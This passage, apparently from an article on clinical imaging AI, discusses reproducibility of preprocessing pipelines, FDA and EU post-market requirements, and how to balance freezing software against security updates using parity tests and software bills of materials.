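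Their sample text is a good description, but it still leaves out a lot. It specifies a CT window with a level of 50 and a width of 100, conversion to 8 bits, normalisation, and resizing to 224 × 224 pixels. It doesn't specify the interpolation method, whether the software smooths the image before resizing, or how it rounds. The sample software list includes Python, PyTorch and scikit-learn, but no DICOM reader or image library.

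Kline and colleagues also ask for robustness tests. One example is to shrink the test images to a quarter of their resolution and enlarge them again, which would show how sensitive the model is to a loss of detail. They don't ask for a check that the deployed software produces the same arrays as the research code. A written description also can't prove that the software ran the steps it lists, as Kozłowski points out.

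Regulators can require evidence about the product itself. In May 2025, the FDA authorised Clairity Allix5, which uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. The order, which Innolitics reproduces, sets rules for all products of this type. Manufacturers must provide test data showing that the software "ensures input radiological images are adequate for processing". They must also state which images are compatible and show that results are reproducible across equipment and patient positions.

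The FDA also requires a plan for monitoring these products after release, including ways to identify why performance has changed. The order doesn't specifically require a parity test, and an image that is adequate on arrival can still be processed incorrectly in a later step. Tzanis and Klontzas note that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems after they reach the market.

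### Freezing software or installing updates

Freezing every library keeps a pipeline stable but leaves known security flaws in place. This is especially risky for software that opens files from other hospitals, because an attacker could use a malicious file to exploit a flaw in an image decoder. The longer a hospital delays updates, the more changes it has to test at once when it installs them.

A practical compromise is to freeze the software between releases and repeat the parity test for each update. The developer installs the update on a separate copy, runs the stored test files through the old and new versions, and compares the outputs at every stage. If all differences are within the set tolerances, the update can go ahead. Otherwise, the developer can look for a version that contains only the security fix, restore the old behaviour through a setting, or retrain and revalidate the model.

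A software bill of materials lists a product's software components. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the developer can use the list to check whether the product contains that library and work out which preprocessing steps to test most carefully. Clairity included a software bill of materials in the security documentation for its FDA submission.

When a security flaw is too urgent to wait for a full parity test, the hospital could install the fix immediately and suspend the AI product until the test is complete. Radiologists would continue to read scans without the product. This is easier if the test files and expected results are ready in advance. Running 300 files through the updated pipeline at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes.
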